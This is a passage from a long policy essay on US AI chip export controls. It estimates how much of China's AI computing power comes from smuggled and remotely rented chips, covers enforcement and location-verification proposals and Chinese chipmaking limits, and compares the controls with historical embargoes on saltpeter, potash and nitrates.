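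The rule also has gaps. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the videos or products that an app shows its users. These run on the same chips as other AI models, so a data center owner will have to know what its customer is computing as well as who the customer is. A Chinese company can also rent less than the limit of 12 million TPP from each of several unconnected data centers. It could run copies of a finished model this way, though it would struggle to train a large one, because the chips used in training must communicate constantly.

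### How much of China's computing power is this?

Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together "probably make up almost half" of China's AI computing power. One could arrive at such a figure from two other estimates.

The research group Epoch AI combined allegations of diverted or missing chips with an estimate of the resale market based on the number of vendors and the size of their deals. The total by the end of 2025 was equal in computing power to almost 300,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022. This was a quarter of what China had legally imported or made itself. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding more than 60 percent to China's computing power.

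If legal imports and domestic production come to 100 units, smuggling adds 25 and rental at least 60. The leaked share is then:

(25 + 60) ÷ (100 + 25 + 60) = 46 percent

King's percentage might apply to the smuggled chips as well as the legal ones, which would raise rental to 75 units and the share to 50 percent. Both inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and the table shows how much that would change the results.

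| Assumption | Smuggled | Rented | Leaked share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both half as large | 12.5 | 30 | 30% |
| As estimated | 25 | 60 | 46% |
| Both twice as large | 50 | 120 | 63% |

This agreement with Grunewald's figure is weaker support than it seems, because Epoch AI's resale estimate draws on his earlier work and King published hers in the same newsletter as his. That earlier work, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a central estimate of 140,000. Epoch AI calls its own total neither an upper nor a lower bound, since courts have not tested most of the allegations and some smuggling has surely escaped notice. Two people told The Information, a technology news site, that a single intermediary helped arrange shipments of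 about 240,000 banned chips into China. That network alone could change these estimates, though some of its chips may be the same ones that Megaspeed bought.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates of China's total, which its editors trust to within a factor of ten but not much more precisely. It attributes the uncertainty mainly to remote access and smuggling. Leakage almost certainly supplies a large part of China's AI computing power, but no one can show whether the share is a third or a half.

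Even with leakage on this scale, the controls have kept the total number of chips small, and smuggled and rented chips are a large share of that total. King thinks the restrictions on chip sales appear to be working overall, and treats rental as the exception.

### Enforcement and proof of location

The Bureau of Industry and Security has few people for this work. It had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia while the trade through Malaysia and Singapore was growing. Congress gave the agency $191 million for 2025 and $235 million for 2026 to cover every kind of controlled export. Megaspeed alone spent about twenty times the 2026 amount on chips.

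It therefore relies on the sellers to help enforce the controls. McGuire thinks the Megaspeed case showed the risks of leaving enforcement to private companies. The English crown also relied on a private firm to find illegal gunpowder, but that firm made gunpowder itself and wanted to stop rival mills from selling. Nvidia earns money whether or not its chips stay in Singapore, as long as it doesn't know where they go. Since the scandal, Nvidia has appointed a chief compliance officer and a head of global intelligence, and its board has set up a committee on export controls. Huang told the Senate that smuggling was too complex for any company to stop alone.

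A chip that could prove its own location would make both officials and sellers less dependent on warehouse visits. In the usual proposal, a trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so:

maximum distance (km) = 200 × round-trip time (ms) ÷ 2

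If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers away. Kuala Lumpur is within that range. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make it arrive faster than physics allows.

To cheat a location check, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and put it in a device near the server, which is difficult on well-designed hardware. It is easier to stop the chip from responding. A missing response does not show where a chip has gone, but it would have alerted Nvidia within days, instead of years, that some of Megaspeed's chips needed to be inspected in person. Location checks also cannot show whether Alibaba is using a chip that really is in Malaysia.

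Nvidia has developed software called Fleet Intelligence that Huang said would help detect smuggling. When the company announced a tool of this kind in December 2025, installing it was optional, and smugglers presumably won't install it. The Chip Security Act would make some form of verification compulsory, but this could also deter honest buyers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained tracking or shutdown functions, and Nvidia denied that it did.

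### What Chinese chipmakers can produce

Chinese firms have gained a large share of China's AI chip market. The research firm IDC counted about four million AI accelerator cards sold in China in 2025, Reuters reported. Nvidia supplied 55 percent and Chinese firms 41 percent. Huawei sold about half of the Chinese total, followed by the chip units of Alibaba and Baidu, and by Cambricon. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that his company held 95 percent of the market four years earlier.

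Counting cards overstates the computing power that Chinese firms supply, because their chips are weaker. According to the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. American firms will produce about 6.89 million, mostly at TSMC's plants in Taiwan, so Huawei's output is about 1 to 2 percent of the American total. If other Chinese firms together match Huawei, as they did in the 2025 card count, China's share is still only 2 to 5 percent. Both institutes favor strict controls, but the gap would be very wide even if they underestimated Huawei by a factor of three.

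Two shortages could explain why Huawei makes so few chips. One is in the factories that print them. The most advanced process requires ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which the Dutch government has never allowed the company to sell to China. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, instead uses ASML's older machines and exposes each layer several times, which takes longer and ruins more chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine that had not yet made a working chip. According to McGuire, the MATCH Act would also ban sales of the best older machines to China.

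The chip research firm SemiAnalysis doubts that factory capacity is the main limit. In September 2025 it conservatively estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers (the silicon discs that hold the chips) a month by the end of that year, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Huawei's Ascend AI processors, it could make tens of millions of dies (single pieces of silicon) a year. Huawei's 910C processor combines two dies.

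If one B300 is worth five to eight Huawei chips, the estimate of Huawei's actual output comes to between 310,000 and 1.3 million chips in 2026. Making them would take at most 2.6 million dies, a small part of what SemiAnalysis thinks SMIC could print. SMIC also has to make phone chips, and a smaller share of its dies may be usable than SemiAnalysis assumes, but neither seems enough to explain such a large difference.

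The other shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. The United States barred its export to China in December 2024, but Huawei had built up a stockpile by then. Each 910C uses eight stacks, and China's main memory maker, CXMT, was only beginning to produce them.

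Huawei responded by designing its own memory. In September 2025 it announced the Ascend 950PR, with a stated memory speed of 1.6 terabytes per second, about half that of the H100. The Hudson Institute says that four years after Nvidia introduced the H100, the 950PR still lags behind it overall.

Some of Huawei's earlier output came from leakage. In 2024 researchers found a TSMC-made die inside a Huawei processor. TSMC had made it for a Chinese design firm, Sophgo, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies later reported that Huawei had obtained more than two million dies this way. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei. Counts of Ascend chips from 2024 and 2025 therefore overstate Chinese manufacturing unless they exclude chips made with these dies. The November 2026 rule makes this route harder for foreign chip designers to use by narrowing the ways TSMC or Samsung can presume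 an order is harmless.

### Doing more with fewer chips

Chinese laboratories have also learned to train good models with less computing power. The best-known example is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024. According to its technical report, training took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, or about 57 days. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run cost $5.6 million. That figure excludes earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips.

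To save computing power, DeepSeek built a model that has 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, but uses only 37 billion of them for each word or part of a word. It also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. Its engineers wrote special code to work around the H800's chip-to-chip links, which Nvidia had slowed to comply with American export rules.

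DeepSeek still used American chips. The H800 was legal to sell to China until the autumn of 2023 and had as much raw computing power as the banned H100. Together, DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had a TPP of about 32 million, nearly three times what a Chinese company can now rent from one foreign data center without a license. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

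Later Chinese models are even harder to use as evidence. If the documents about Moonshot's rented servers are accurate, its Kimi models owe some of their ability to banned hardware. They may also owe some to American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, which they could use as training material. Such copying reduces the computing power a laboratory needs, but it works only while there is a stronger model to copy.

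### Did the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Huang has been the most prominent critic of the controls. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang criticizes US curbs on AI chip sales* (2025) reports that in May 2025 he called them a "failure" and said Chinese researchers would simply use the second-best chips. He has an obvious interest in selling to China, but sales figures give him some support. Cambricon's revenue in the first half of 2025 was more than forty times what it had been a year earlier. Before the controls, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance could buy the world's best chips and had little reason to struggle with Huawei's software, but afterwards they had to. The new customers gave Chinese chipmakers money and, just as important, outside engineers who found the faults.

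Brookings also cites Huawei, which the United States cut off from advanced chips in 2019 and 2020. Within a few years, Huawei was again selling phones with advanced chips that could compete with American products.

Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the American controls of 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, and its "Made in China 2025" plan of the following year led to a target of making 70 percent of the chips it used. At that time China could still buy almost any chip it wanted. A second fund in 2019 had 204 billion yuan, and a third in 2024 had 344 billion. Each of these followed new American restrictions, so the increases could be a response to them or a continuation of the existing policy.

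The two sides are partly talking about different things, one about what the Chinese government wanted and the other about what Chinese companies bought. The government wanted independence regardless of American controls, but it took the controls to get companies to start buying Chinese AI chips in large numbers. Beijing might have forced them to switch eventually, as it did when it discouraged purchases of the H20 and H200. It could hardly have done so in 2022, when Huawei had little to offer and switching would have crippled the country's AI laboratories.

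The controls on lithography machines and memory have the opposite effect, because they limit how many chips the new customers can get, and so far this effect seems to be the larger one. Chinese chipmakers can sell everything they make, but four years after the first rule they make only a few percent of what American firms do. An embargo on chips without one on chipmaking machines would probably have helped Huawei a great deal.

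### China's mineral controls

China can cut off inputs too. It refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, and produces nearly all the gallium, which is used in radar and some specialized chips. It began requiring licenses for exports of gallium and germanium in August 2023. On December 3, 2024, a day after the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

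In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, China required licenses for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Shortages followed within weeks, and Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week in May. In October China announced a much broader rule, which would have required a Chinese license for many foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. It worked like the American foreign direct product rule and singled out buyers making advanced chips.

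In response to the threat, the United States temporarily gave up a chip enforcement measure to protect its supply of magnets. In September 2025 the Commerce Department had extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by firms already on it, which would have closed a common route around the controls. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea on October 30, the United States suspended that rule for a year, and China suspended its October controls for the same period. China also suspended its ban on the three metals until November 2026, but kept the licensing requirements it had imposed in April 2025.

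In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds write that the United States could bargain with China over the controls or enforce them robustly, and they expect something in between. The more an American government fears for its supply of minerals, the more it will be tempted to bargain.

China's controls leak as well. Between December 2024 and April 2025, the United States imported 3,834 tons of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico, according to a Reuters analysis of customs records. That was almost as much as in the previous three years combined, and neither country mines much antimony. Thailand is also on one of the main suspected routes for smuggling chips into China.

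American substitutes are under construction, and this time the government is trying to protect them from a fall in prices. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, which runs the country's only large rare earth mine, and guaranteed it $110 a kilogram for its main magnet metals for ten years. The market price was then a little over half that. The potash plant at Searles Lake had no price guarantee after the First World War.

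## Do the differences between chips and nitrates change the answer?

Once purified, potash from Nebraska fed crops as well as potash from Stassfurt, and synthetic sodium nitrate is the same compound that Chile mined. A country that loses its supply of such a material can replace it by producing more of the same material. AI chips are harder to replace, because a domestic chip can be much worse than an imported one, and imported chips keep improving. Chips also differ from nitrates in ways that help smugglers and foreign users.

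| Feature | Saltpeter, potash and nitrates | AI chips | Effect on control of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of producers | Thousands of families in Bihar, over 100 works in Chile | A few firms, and only one at some stages | Easier |
| Copying production | Nine months for the German army's needs, after a decade of research | China is still far behind after four years | Easier |
| Weight | Hundreds of thousands of tons a year | Thousands of tons | Harder |
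| Traceability | One batch looks like another | Serial numbers and heavy power use | Easier, if someone checks |
| Effect of use | Uses up the material | Leaves the chip working | Harder |
| Obsolescence | None | About four years for the largest training runs | Easier |
| Use from abroad | Impossible | Possible over a network | Harder |
| Better methods | Small savings | Large savings every year | Harder for any fixed ability, but not for keeping a lead |

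### Copying a moving target

Chipmaking is more concentrated than the nuclear trade. Some steps depend on a single company, while *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* cites a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries.

When BASF began making concentrated nitric acid in 1915, its acid was as good as any made from Chilean nitrate. A Chinese firm that matched Nvidia's H100 today would be matching a chip from 2022. The conversions in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that a B200, a Blackwell chip announced in 2024, does the work of about 2.5 H100s. SpaceDaily reports that Nvidia promised its 2026 generation, Rubin, would have 7.5 times Blackwell's performance. That figure appears to compare whole racks, so 2.5 times every two years is a safer estimate for single chips.

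At that rate, Huawei is three and a half to four and a half years behind Nvidia, based on the Hudson Institute's estimate that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. If Huawei improves only as fast as Nvidia, it will never catch up. It can partly make up for weaker chips by supplying more of them. But according to Epoch AI, Huawei's chips in 2025 were spread among many developers and had high defect rates, which made large training runs difficult.

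### Small cargoes that leave traces

Germany used 750,000 tons of Chilean nitrate in 1913, all of it shipped by sea, where the Royal Navy could stop it. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers moved 466,000 AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. In eight-chip servers weighing around 130 kilograms each, those chips would weigh about 7,600 tons in total, or 1 percent of one year's nitrate. Chips are also not radioactive, so the detectors that catch uranium at ports cannot find them.

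Trade statistics do record some of this traffic. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) found that China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that goes through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. Ordinary servers account for some of the gap, but servers arriving from Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests they contained AI chips.

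The same article estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China. That is roughly a million chips, about twice Epoch AI's estimate, but the article's figure covers a longer period and relies partly on private data.

These methods reveal smuggling only after it has happened. Some researchers want chips to carry meters that count their computations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that such meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began at the end of 2026, meters would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, and many chips sold without them would still be running.

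### Spent powder and aging chips

Training a model does not use up chips the way firing a gun uses up gunpowder. In 1788 France had 2,265 tons of gunpowder in store and needed about 1,500 tons a year, so without new supplies the stock would have lasted a year and a half.

A smuggled AI chip can be useful for most of a decade, whereas a smuggled barrel of gunpowder was used up once someone fired it. Cloud companies usually retire chips after seven to nine years. Goedecke cites a claim by the head of Amazon's cloud business in February 2026 that the business had never retired an A100 server, a type first sold in 2020. At one American supercomputing center, operators replaced only 0.36 percent of their A100s and 0.82 percent of their H100s a year, though these rates come from just six replacements. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, traces the often-quoted failure rate of 9 percent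 a year to Meta's account of training its Llama 3 model and points out that it counts interruptions to the work, many of which a restart fixes.

Chips do fall behind, however. Epoch AI looked at the five chip designs since 2017 that have dropped out of frontier training, meaning the ten largest training runs to date. They lasted a median of 3.9 years from release to their last frontier model, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. A state that keeps the newest chips for itself can therefore recover from past leakage, at least in training.

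Old chips still run trained models well. Analysts quoted by Fortune (2025) say that for this work "chip quantity can substitute for cutting-edge quality". Renting an A100 cost $4.10 an hour in 2020 and costs $1.02 to $1.58 now, which is still more than the roughly 40 cents an hour its owner spends to run it. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that one cloud company has rented out its A100s into 2029.

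Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argues that an old chip can become worthless before it breaks, because a newer one earns more from the same electricity. This is true for an owner who can buy the newer chip, but a Chinese company that cannot will keep the old one as long as it covers its running costs. The controls therefore lengthen the useful life of the chips that get past them.

### Needing fewer chips

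Gunpowder makers could not save much saltpeter, but AI developers keep reducing the computing power they need. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the amount required to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. Over five years, or 60 months, the saving is:

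reduction = 2^(60 ÷ months needed to halve)

This gives a 181-fold reduction at eight months and about a 20-fold reduction at 14 months. If a similar pace continues, chip controls cannot keep a particular ability out of China for long. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* likewise suggests that such controls may affect when an ability spreads rather than whether it does.

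Better algorithms do not necessarily close the gap between a country with more chips and one with fewer. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the past gain in efficiency came from methods that save more compute at larger scales, which favors whoever has more chips. The Hudson Institute notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek still describe access to advanced chips as their main constraint.

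Caputo warns in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that export controls are based on the assumption that progress comes from ever larger pretraining runs, the first stage of training. Newer models also gain ability by reasoning longer before they answer. This reasoning takes a lot of computing power, but the chips don't all have to be in one place, so older and scattered chips become more useful.

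### Using chips from another country

An army needed physical possession of saltpeter to use it, but a company can train a model on chips in another country. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill to control such remote access, had passed the House with bipartisan support by May 2026 (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Industry groups and foreign governments were wary of giving Washington such broad power over an international service.

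The Commerce Department issued its own rule in November, and it seems to have had an immediate effect. Nanos and colleagues cite a report that Nvidia told its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries the rule names. Data center owners with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips. But Chinese companies can still build data centers in the United States and use them remotely from China.

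Finished models are even harder to contain than computing time. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them, unlike a barrel of gunpowder, and running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

### A five-year estimate for China

Some of these differences can go into a single equation:

next year's computing power = this year's − retired chips + legal imports + smuggled chips + newly rented capacity + domestic output

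ChinaTalk estimated China's total AI computing power at 2.7 million H100-equivalents by counting chips and 2.8 million by adding up demand. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. The two analysts who made the estimates did not compare results until they had finished.

Epoch AI's figures suggest that about 1.9 million of these were inside China at the end of 2025, including 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, which leaves some 800,000 rented abroad. Epoch AI's lower smuggling figure of almost 300,000 covers only publicly alleged cases.

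The estimate uses these assumptions:

- Retired chips: 10 percent of the chips inside China each year, an illustrative figure. Foreign owners replace the chips they rent out.
- Legal imports: 40,000 a year, Grunewald's estimate of the H200s that have entered mainland China since December 2025.
- Smuggled chips: 480,000 a year, Epoch AI's median for 2025.
- Newly rented capacity: zero, on the illustrative assumption that new rentals only replace those that end.
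- Domestic output: 550,000 in 2026, rising by a third each year. The starting figure takes the middle of the Institute for Progress's estimate for Huawei, counts a B300 as 2.5 H100s and doubles the result to include other Chinese firms. The growth rate matches SemiAnalysis's forecast for SMIC's advanced factories through 2027.

The table shows the result in thousands of H100-equivalents, rounded.

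| Year | Retired | Legal and smuggled imports | Domestic output | Total at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | – | – | – | 2,700 |
| 2026 | 190 | 520 | 550 | 3,580 |
| 2027 | 278 | 520 | 733 | 4,555 |
| 2028 | 376 | 520 | 978 | 5,678 |
| 2029 | 488 | 520 | 1,304 | 7,014 |
| 2030 | 621 | 520 | 1,738 | 8,650 |

China's computing power triples in five years, but its 2030 total is half of what American firms will produce in 2026 alone, about 17 million H100-equivalents.

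The next table changes one assumption at a time. The smuggling range is Epoch AI's for 2025. The high figure for legal imports is based on Beijing admitting as many H200s each year as were waiting in Hong Kong. The 26 percent retirement rate corresponds to a chip becoming useless after 3.9 years. The rental range and the growth rates for domestic output are illustrative.

| Term | Low case | Total in 2030 (millions) | High case | Total in 2030 (millions) |
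|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic output | 310,000 a year, no growth | 5.3 | 800,000, growing by two-thirds a year | 16.9 |
| Smuggled chips | 190,000 a year | 7.5 | 1.29 million a year | 12.0 |
| Retired chips | 26 percent a year | 6.5 | 1 percent a year | 10.4 |
| Rented capacity | All rentals end | 7.9 | Grows by 400,000 a year | 10.7 |
| Legal imports | None | 8.5 | 600,000 a year | 10.9 |

Domestic output changes the 2030 total most, though this depends on the ranges chosen. Its range is the widest because nobody knows how fast China can make high-bandwidth memory. At the end of 2027, smuggling still matters more. Its low and high cases differ by 2.1 million, compared with 1.5 million for domestic output.

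Rhodium Group's scenarios show a similar pattern. With strict enforcement, the United States has 12 times as much computing power as China in 2027. By 2030 the ratio is 17 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly and 5 if it grows fast. If Washington instead lets Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies, those ratios fall to 5 and 3.

If all new supply stopped, 59 percent of the chips in China would still be working after five years at the 10 percent annual retirement rate, whereas France's powder would have run out in 18 months. The equation leaves out better methods, which could matter more than anything in it. Even a 20-fold saving from such methods is much larger than the threefold difference between the best and worst cases for domestic output.

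### Objections to arguing from precedent

Even with all these adjustments, a few old embargoes are limited evidence about chips. About ten cases cannot establish how often controls fail. If the true success rate were 26 percent, ten unconnected embargoes would still all fail about one time in twenty. The actual cases are also connected, since the same war cut off both German nitrate and American potash. But a few cases are enough to disprove a sweeping claim. Germany's nitric acid shows that a cut-off can produce a quick substitute, while American potash, which took 21 years to outsell imports in peacetime, shows that it does not always do so.

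The best-known cases may also be unusual. Haber and Bosch's successful substitute is much better remembered than the wartime potash plants that closed or the failed ammonia plant at Muscle Shoals, which makes substitution look easier than it was. If any governments gave up on chemical weapons because they lacked the ingredients, they left little evidence. The choice of material also affects the conclusion, since a history of German oil in 1944 would make denial look much more effective.

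Looking at every country that tried to solve the same problem can reduce this bias. Five countries set out to make synthetic ammonia between 1909 and 1921, and all of them succeeded within two to eight years. But they all had industry and money, so we can learn little from their record about countries that didn't.

These controls also had different purposes. The English crown wanted powder for itself, the East India Company wanted revenue, and the potash syndicate wanted higher prices. The syndicate's members had profited by the time New Mexico's mines opened, half a century after its first agreement, so it was hardly a failure for them. A verdict on whether a past control succeeded therefore doesn't automatically apply to chips.

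Lead times and leakage depend less on the controlling state's motives, but they do depend on how urgently the buyer needs the input. Germany replaced nitrate during a war for survival, while the United States could import cheap potash again by 1922 and had less reason to hurry. China is at peace but treats chips as a matter of national security, so its urgency is between the two.

Ignoring history would not avoid these problems, because anyone who forecasts Chinese chip output has to assume how fast an industry can grow under an embargo, and most of the evidence on that comes from earlier embargoes.
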